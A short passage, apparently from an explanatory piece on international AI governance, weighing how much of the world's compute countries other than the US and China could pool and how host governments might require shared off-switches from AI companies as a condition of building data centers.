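The United States would give up the most compute, and its president opposes global rules. Without the United States and China, members could pool less than a fifth of the world's compute, and American companies own much of that. But those companies need land and electricity, and host governments could require shared off-switches in return. Governments would have the best chance of getting a company to agree before it starts building, when they can still turn it away.
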